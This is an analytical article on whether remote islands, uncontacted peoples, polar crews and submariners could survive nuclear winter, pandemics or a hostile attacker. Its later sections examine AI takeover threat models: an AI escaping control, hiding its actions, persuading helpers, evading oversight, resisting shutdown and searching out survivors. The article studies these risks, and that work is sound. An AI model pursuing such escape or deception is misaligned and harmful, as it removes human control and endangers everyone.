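Nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas start large fires, which can send smoke into the stratosphere. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that rain does not wash it out at that height, so it spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight for several years. Large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts can also darken the sky, with sulphur or dust as well as soot.

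In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated how many people could starve after a nuclear war. Cosmos' *A nuclear war could starve five billion people* reports that a war between India and Pakistan could starve between 255 million and 2.5 billion people within two years. A war between the United States and Russia could kill 360 million people at first and starve five billion more, which would still leave more than two billion alive.

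The amount of soot is the main point of dispute. Xia's team modelled up to 150 million tonnes, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Reisner and colleagues expect fires to produce and spread much less. In an online summary of their later work, Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate of 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia, with a range of 14 to 66 million. The amount makes a large difference to northern countries. In early results from Xia's team, American food production falls by 59% with 27 million tonnes of soot and by 99% with 150 million. If the lower estimates are right, many more people would survive in places that are not isolated.

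Xia and colleagues also assumed that international food trade would stop, according to *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system*. This may be too pessimistic for countries that could still trade, but it is realistic for an island that no ship visits. According to the same review, shortages of fertiliser and pesticides would reduce harvests further, though farmers who already use neither would avoid this loss.

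*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines how smoke from a nuclear war would block some ultraviolet light while damage to the ozone layer would let more through. For a larger war, the researchers estimated about 17,000 fewer skin-cancer deaths over a century, or 1,100 fewer after accounting for people who would already have died of famine. For a smaller war, with 5 million tonnes of soot, they estimated additional skin-cancer deaths. Both changes are tiny compared with the deaths from blast, radiation and famine, so skin cancer would hardly affect whether a group survived.

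### Which islands could feed themselves

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, used early results from Xia's team to look for islands that could still feed their people. They reduced the food energy that each country produced per person in 2013 by the modelled percentage. An island passed if it still produced at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. Only five of 38 island states passed in the most severe case. The table gives preprint figures, some of which changed slightly before publication.

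| Island state | Food produced in 2013 (kcal per person per day) | With 150 million tonnes of soot | People it could feed beyond its own population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | None; too little for 145,000 of its own |
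| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | None; too little for 44 million of its own |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | None; too little for 61 million of its own |

The last three states passed in the mildest case, with 5 million tonnes of soot, but the other 30 failed even then. That little soot reduces harvests only slightly in most places, so most of the 30 probably failed because they already import much of their food.

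People could survive even in a country that fails the test. The Philippines would produce enough food for about 49 million people, if they could obtain and share it. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that some Indonesian and Philippine islands might do much better than their national averages.

They then compared the eight states in the table on 13 measures of resilience, including energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, political stability and education. Australia came first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. Indonesia and Mauritius came fourth and fifth, ahead of Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, even though they could not feed everyone in the severe case and the two Pacific states could. They ranked higher because a good score for schools or manufacturing can make up for a shortage of food. That may be reasonable when choosing a society to restart industry, but for avoiding extinction Vanuatu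 and the Solomon Islands should rank above Indonesia and Mauritius. Vanuatu's food production falls by only 4% in the model, and people in both Pacific states could live without much of what modern industry supplies.

New Zealand's milk powder exports alone could meet about 90% of its people's food energy needs in a severe nuclear winter. But the country depends on imported fuel and machine parts, and Boyd and Wilson think that without trade it could fall back to roughly eighteenth-century farming. Such a collapse could kill many New Zealanders and make it impossible to restart industry from there, but it would probably leave far more survivors than a lasting population needs.

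### Fishing islands, tropical foragers and polar stations

The food models cover countries and major crops, so they apply only indirectly to most isolated groups. In *No Place to Hide*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents to find which places would best withstand several kinds of global catastrophe. They count heavy reliance on fishing as a weakness when sunlight falls. Catches would drop in most waters, though they might rise in parts of the tropics. Catches also dropped in many regions after the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815. Seaweed could replace some of the lost food, especially around the Pacific.

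A small island that exports seafood would have some spare food. Tristan da Cunha's people, for example, could eat the lobster they now sell. Their potatoes, the crop they depend on most, would be at greater risk because a cooler, darker summer could ruin them. The surrounding ocean would moderate the cold, but Vanuatu's modest losses may not apply to a temperate island in the South Atlantic. Atolls are in warmer latitudes, but their thin soils leave little room for a poorer harvest.

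The evidence on Amazonian foragers is thinner still. Winstead and Jacobson, in *Forest Resource Availability after Nuclear War or Other Sun-Blocking Catastrophes*, note that few studies have looked specifically at how nuclear winter would affect forests, which help feed more than a billion people. According to Modern Farmer's *What a Nuclear Winter Would Mean for Food Production* (2022), the pair found that light near the equator could fall below 40% of normal after an all-out war. Tropical trees might then produce less fruit, and the animals that eat it would decline. Foragers could move and change their diet, but all the groups in a region would be looking for substitutes at once.

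Humans survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, which gives some reason for hope. According to Jehn and colleagues, India and sub-Saharan Africa seem to have remained fairly habitable afterwards. Beckstead thought that today's isolated peoples would be in a similar position to the survivors. But there were many more survivors than there are people in uncontacted groups today, and the species could have survived even if many individual bands died out.

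Weak sunlight would not immediately affect Antarctic crews, who live on stored food. The winter staff at McMurdo might have enough food for about 18 months, but soot from an all-out war could remain in the atmosphere for more than a decade. Colder seas could also keep ships away for longer each year. Winstead and Jacobson found that farming and gathering food would be impossible in high-latitude countries such as Russia and the United States. Crews who escaped north would therefore need to reach a place like New Zealand, which could still produce food.

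Submariners would have even less time. A crew would have three or four months of food left on average, so it would have to land within the first year. Xia's estimates of crop losses are for the second year after the war. The crew would therefore arrive before the worst of the famine, and its hosts would have to feed it through the years that followed.

### Threats and groups compared

The grid combines these findings with the evidence on quarantines, supplies and access. The ratings are judgements about how well a typical group would survive, regardless of whether it could rebuild industry.

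| Group | Pandemic spread by people | Nuclear attack | Years of weak sunlight | End of trade | Large tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted peoples | Good until someone brings the infection in, then very poor | Good | Uncertain; less cooling in the tropics | Good | Good inland, poor on North Sentinel |
| Farmers and herders far from roads | Moderate: infection arrives later | Good in most countries | Poor in the north, better in the tropics and the south | Good if they need few imports | Good inland |
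| Small remote islands | Good if they close in time | Good | Moderate on fertile tropical islands, poor on atolls | Moderate at first, then dependent on local food | Poor, especially on atolls |
| Australia and New Zealand | Good if they close in time | Moderate: Australia is an American ally | Good | Many survivors, but industry may collapse | Poor on coasts, good inland |
| Antarctic winter crews | Good until the first visitors | Good | Good until stores run out | Good until stores run out | Poor at low coastal stations |
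| Cargo crews at sea | Depends on the last port | Good away from ports | Weeks or months, unless the cargo is food | Weeks or months | Good in deep water |
| Submarine crews on patrol | Good if they sailed before the spread | Moderate: hidden, but their bases are targets | Months | Months | Good in deep water |

Jehn and colleagues report that regions that use little fertiliser and pesticide should keep producing about as much food as now if electricity and industry failed. Turchin and Green list tsunamis and diseases carried by birds among the main weaknesses of islands. Deep water protects ships and submarines from a tsunami that could destroy an atoll.

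Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place on Earth is resilient to every threat, and rate Australia highest overall. Their agreement with Boyd and Wilson is not fully independent, because Boyd co-wrote the review and it draws on his earlier studies. They describe their comparison of countries as illustrative, since it depends partly on how often each country appears in the documents they reviewed.

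A large nuclear war would affect nearly every group in the grid. It could destroy the ports that ships and submarines need, stop deliveries to islands and Antarctica, and ruin harvests even for isolated farmers. An asteroid that hit the ocean could also combine threats, causing tsunamis and then darkening the sky, although scientists disagree about how large the waves would be.

The best refuges would attract people from worse ones. Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even "limited" nuclear war would starve billions* reports that Xia's team expected refugees from Asia to travel to Australia and New Zealand. Australia might have enough food for millions of refugees, but a small island would not. If an epidemic followed the war, any island that admitted refugees could also let in the disease. Beckstead considered only one catastrophe at a time, so his classification does not cover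 a war followed by an epidemic.

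## Whether isolation protects against an attacker who searches

Unlike soot or a virus, a searching attacker would look for the people it had missed. It could be a state or a small group of people, but most writing on the subject concerns an artificial intelligence that has escaped human control. Nobody has faced such an attacker, so the evidence consists of arguments, a few historical parallels and some arithmetic. This evidence is much weaker than the records of quarantines or supply ships.

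### RAND's test of the extinction claim

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed, and then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a global collapse with survivors as extinction.

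The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They judged that a nuclear war would leave survivors even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Deliberate and extreme heating of the planet could in principle leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as calling this a true extinction threat, but saying it was unclear how an AI would be instrumental in it.

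Isolated people mattered most in the pandemic case. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and he points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to kill the communities that "would inevitably isolate themselves" from such a pandemic. The team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

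The 800,000 survivors would be thinly spread. At one in 10,000, a town of 50,000 would have about five, and most villages would have none. A few thousand people in communities that the disease never reached would be much better placed to avoid extinction, so the argument depends more on isolation than on the total number of survivors.

"Inevitably" is also too strong, because most of the countries that tried maritime quarantine in 1918 failed to keep influenza out.

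Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. It would need the last because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. He thinks meeting all four conditions would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build an AI that met them, perhaps without intending to.

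An attacker might not need to find everyone. The RAND team noted that a failed attempt might still end in extinction, because a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, even if it was large enough to sustain itself.

### Whether the last survivors would be worth hunting

Beckstead was much more pessimistic than RAND. He thought a runaway AI could probably kill any survivors, but gave no argument for this. His confidence that uncontacted peoples would survive was limited to disasters in which nobody was trying to kill everyone. He could not see how a conventional war would destroy them unless somebody set out to destroy all human societies, as a searching attacker would.

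Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might leave small remote groups alone because of the effort needed to reach them. They make a similar point about ordinary wars, in which ignoring a remote island may take less effort than reaching it.

Their own example shows where this argument is weak. During the Second World War, German ships used remote, unpopulated islands in the Arctic and the Southern Ocean as secret bases. The Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, to look for hidden Germans. Remoteness had helped conceal the ships, but navies with many other demands on them still thought an uninhabited island worth searching, because the people who might be there were armed. The roughly 45 people who now live at a scientific station on Kerguelen would give an attacker much less reason to come.

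Turchin and Green acknowledge that the AI's calculation could also change. Population growth is one reason it might. A group of 50 people that grew by 2% a year, about the rate on Tristan da Cunha before 1961, would number roughly 19,000 after 300 years. It would then be a more serious rival, and its fields, boats and smoke would be much easier to see. An attacker could avoid most of the search by waiting for survivors to become visible. The argument that searching isn't worth the effort is therefore plausible for a few decades but weak over centuries.

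### An attacker with unlimited time

RAND's critics object that an AI would not need to hurry. They point out that conquerors seldom take power by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands had nearly nine million people, and its army surrendered soon after German bombers killed roughly a thousand of them in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control of the world by force, threats or deception could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. On this view RAND studied the wrong obstacle, because taking control requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone directly.

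The objection is strongest against RAND's condition about human maintainers. An AI that killed most people first would lose the workers who kept its power stations and computers running, but one that took control first could replace them before killing anyone.

The example of Rotterdam applies less to isolated people, because nobody can surrender for the Sentinelese as Dutch commanders could for soldiers who took their orders. A government's collapse would not reveal to an attacker where a nomadic band was camping. The critics also assume that a loss of control would be permanent, which is itself a prediction.

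Unlimited time makes extinction certain only under some conditions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a standard formula for humanity's chance of surviving until a time *t* after an AI takeover:

*M*(*t*) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

Here *m*(*s*) is the hazard, the risk of extinction at each moment if humanity has survived until then. If the hazard stays at 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 years, and extinction is practically certain given enough time.

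The result changes if the hazard fades. If it starts at 5% a year and halves every decade, the total hazard over all future time is only about 0.72, and humanity has a 49% chance of lasting indefinitely. The critics' claim therefore holds only if the attacker remains hostile and capable. The hazard would fall if the attacker broke down, changed its objective or lost interest, and would rise if its sensors improved.

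### Whether an AI would aim to kill everyone

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to extinction into steps and argues that each needs its own evidence. To defeat isolation, a searching attacker must aim to kill everyone, find them, reach them, keep operating after industry fails, and avoid being stopped.

RAND's four conditions cover most of this list but omit finding the survivors, which the follow-up RAND describes would require.

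The attacker's aim is the most disputed of these conditions. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, predicts that large fractions of humanity would die if misaligned AIs took over, but that literal extinction is unlikely. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back rather than stand by while rapid industrial growth killed them incidentally.

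These forecasts matter because isolated groups affect whether humanity survives only when nearly everyone else has died. If Levin is right, there would be few outcomes in which an attacker killed everyone else but had no interest in these groups. Either most other people would also be alive, or the attacker would be trying to kill everybody.

An AI could also cause extinction without searching for anyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* is an essay about why an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. The worry is that it would take the land, energy and materials people need. But Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI able to work throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. An AI still confined to Earth would have much more to gain from taking people's land.

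Isolation would give some protection from an indifferent AI at first, because mines and power plants would probably spread from existing industrial regions. That protection would last until the expansion reached a group's forest or island. Concealment would not help, since the machines would clear the land whether or not anyone knew people lived there. Uncontacted peoples already face a small version of this threat from loggers and miners.

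Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reports that experts generally agree ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are not plotting to end the world. There is no public evidence that any existing system has human extinction as a lasting objective. This is only modest reassurance about future systems, whose objectives nobody can yet examine.

### Whether it could find and reach them

The studies of satellites and aircraft suggest that a searcher would easily find most isolated groups but would have great difficulty finding a few, such as nomads and submariners on patrol. As of late 2026, nobody has published a complete count of any country's uncontacted peoples.

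The agencies and researchers who have looked for isolated peoples so far have had small budgets and have often avoided looking too closely for fear of doing harm. Their failures to find them are weak evidence that an attacker with far greater resources and no such scruples would also fail.

To reach the groups it had found, an AI would need human helpers or capable machines. In separate work on robotics, RAND warned policymakers that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries. RAND also said that existing good security practices could reduce the risk, and that robots' benefits would probably outweigh their risks in most settings.

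The number of robots matters less than where they are. Companies sell robots to factories, warehouses and cities, and very few would be within range of Tristan da Cunha or a camp in the upper Amazon. A machine that works on a warehouse floor may also be useless in a flooded forest or on a beach with heavy surf. Distance would offer little protection if the attacker still controlled long-range ships or aircraft, so reaching the last groups would depend on whether industry kept working.

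### Whether it could outlast the collapse

Advanced AI systems run on specialised computers that need electricity, cooling, repairs and replacement parts, and in 2026 people supply nearly all of these. The RAND team wrote that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down." This is the best-supported obstacle on the list because it follows from how power grids and data centres work now. Without maintenance, some equipment would fail within days or weeks, but a system with its own power source and a stock of parts could last much longer.

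Like a submarine crew, an attacker that still needed human workers could last only as long as its stored supplies, so it would have to find the last survivors before those supplies ran out. Many uncontacted peoples and subsistence farmers don't have this limit and could outlast the attacker, even if they never learned that anyone was looking for them.

The obstacle could disappear if robots became able to run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. The attacker's endurance would then also have no fixed limit, and a delay of a few years would no longer be enough to save a hidden group. Nobody has built an industrial system that can maintain and reproduce itself. How soon anyone could build one is among the main uncertainties in the debate, and it affects isolated peoples more directly than the AI's intelligence does.

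### Whether anyone could stop it

People in isolated groups could do little to stop an attacker, and most would not know it existed. Their survival would depend on others disabling it or on it failing on its own. RAND's *Infinite Potential* gives some idea of how governments might begin to deal with such an attacker. In its exercise, participants played senior American officials who had to recommend what to do about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response. An attacker that could hide its role would gain time.

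According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously. Those cases show that some of this behaviour already occurs, but they fall far short of showing that an AI could resist a determined effort by several governments to shut it down.

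If each of the five conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But they are probably linked, because an AI capable enough to hide from governments and run factories by itself would also be better at finding people. If a single breakthrough would satisfy all five, the chance would be 50%. Several obstacles therefore offer less protection than their number suggests if one advance would remove most of them. The 50% is only an illustration, so the true figure could fall between 3% and 50% or well outside that range.

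### Two hundred groups and a common cause

The same problem arises when we count the groups. Suppose there are 200 isolated groups, close to the 196 on Survival International's list, and an attack has a 95% chance of wiping out each one. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 200 are wiped out is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,000.

Now add a 10% chance of a common cause that reaches every group at once, such as a change to the environment that leaves nowhere habitable. The chance that all die becomes

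0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.1

The common cause makes total extinction almost 3,000 times more likely. Halving the probability of the common cause would halve the probability of total extinction, while having 400 groups would hardly change it.

The calculation that assumes independence also depends heavily on how thorough the attacker is. If each group has a 95% chance of dying, at least one of the 200 almost certainly survives. The chance that all 200 die rises to 13% if each group's chance of dying is 99%, and to 82% if it is 99.9%.

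Nobody knows which of these success rates would apply. This uncertainty acts like a common cause, because an attacker that is better than expected at killing one group is better than expected at killing all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the success rate is 0.999 and a 90% chance that it is 0.95. The overall chance that every group dies is then about 8%. The figure of 0.00004 holds only if the rate is known to be 0.95.

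### Repeated searches

Unlike a natural disaster, which happens once, an attacker can search for isolated groups repeatedly. Suppose there are 200 such groups, each search has an independent 50% chance of finding each group still hidden, and every group found dies. After ten searches, an average of 200 × 0.5^10, or about 0.2 groups, would remain, and the chance that any group had survived would be about 18%.

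Some groups are harder to find than others, however. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding each of 195 groups, but only a 1% chance of finding each of five well-hidden ones. The table gives the average number of groups left in both cases.

| Searches | All 200 groups easy to find | 195 easy, 5 very hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
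| 50 | Almost 0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 1.8 |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.03 |

Five well-hidden groups add more to the chance that anyone survives than the other 195 combined. After ten searches, nearly all the easily found groups are gone, and almost everyone still alive belongs to the five. But after 500 searches, the chance that any of the five remains is only about 3%. An attacker would need about 230 searches on average to find the last group, which would take 19 years at one search a month and more than two centuries at one a year.

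The model also quantifies Turchin and Green's argument about search effort. The first search finds about 98 groups. Once only one hard-to-find group is left, finding it takes 100 searches on average, so the last group takes nearly 10,000 times as much effort to find as a group found in the first search. An attacker that weighed effort against benefit would probably stop long before then.

The attacker might also stop too early. After 20 searches, about four of the five hard groups would typically be left. The chance that the next ten searches would all find nothing is then 0.99^40, or about 67%. An attacker that took ten empty searches as proof of success would probably give up with several groups still alive. To be confident that nobody was left, it would need to know how often its searches missed people, which is hard to estimate without finding the people they missed.

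About four of the hard groups would still be alive if the attacker's machinery failed after two years of monthly searches, but almost certainly none would be if the machinery could maintain itself for a century.

The simple model leaves out several things, most of which favour the attacker. It assumes that each search has the same chance of success, but an attacker would learn from the groups it found and improve its methods. It also assumes that the groups stay equally well hidden. Submariners would be among the hardest to find while on patrol, but most would run out of food and have to land within months. Nomads can stay hidden much longer and might move between searches, which would help them unless they entered an area the attacker had yet to check.

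Hiding also makes it harder for a population to sustain itself. A group that gives up its gardens to avoid notice can probably feed fewer people, and travelling to find partners in other bands leaves tracks. If four hidden bands never met, each could die out from inbreeding, accidents or a run of births of one sex, and the attacker would then have caused total extinction without finding them.

Isolation can delay an attacker that searches and make the last survivors harder to kill, but it doesn't make them immune. The delay helps a great deal if the attacker depends on failing industry, has other uses for its resources, or can still be stopped by somebody elsewhere. It helps little against an attacker that can maintain itself, keeps the same objective and has centuries to spare. Turchin and Green still think that even a 1% increase in the chance of survival deserves consideration, especially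 as nobody has a workable plan for the largest risks, such as unsafe AI.

### When "almost all" is enough

Many people who worry about AI would not be much reassured if some isolated groups survived. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts such events into those that nobody intended and those intended by states, institutions, individuals or an AI. An attack that left alive only the roughly 10,000 people in uncontacted groups would kill about 99.9999% of humanity and still be an omnicide by this definition. The paper's case for prevention therefore does not depend on whether those groups survive.

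Differences in scope explain why Critch and Tsimerman's category of unintended omnicide also seems to conflict with RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident. RAND tested three threats and counted only complete extinction. Critch and Tsimerman include a gradual process in which an economy run by machines stops meeting human needs, and they count it even if a few people survive.

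Other writers use "extinction" or "doom" just as loosely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI and most commonly predict extinction as the result. The label also covers predictions that humanity will survive but permanently lose its civilisation or power. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these outcomes, noting that people could lose all meaningful influence over their future while remaining alive and even prosperous.

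An uncontacted people might notice little change if everyone else lost power to machines, so long as the machines left its forest alone. Its members would keep humanity from going extinct, but they could do almost nothing for the billions of people who had died or lost control of their lives.
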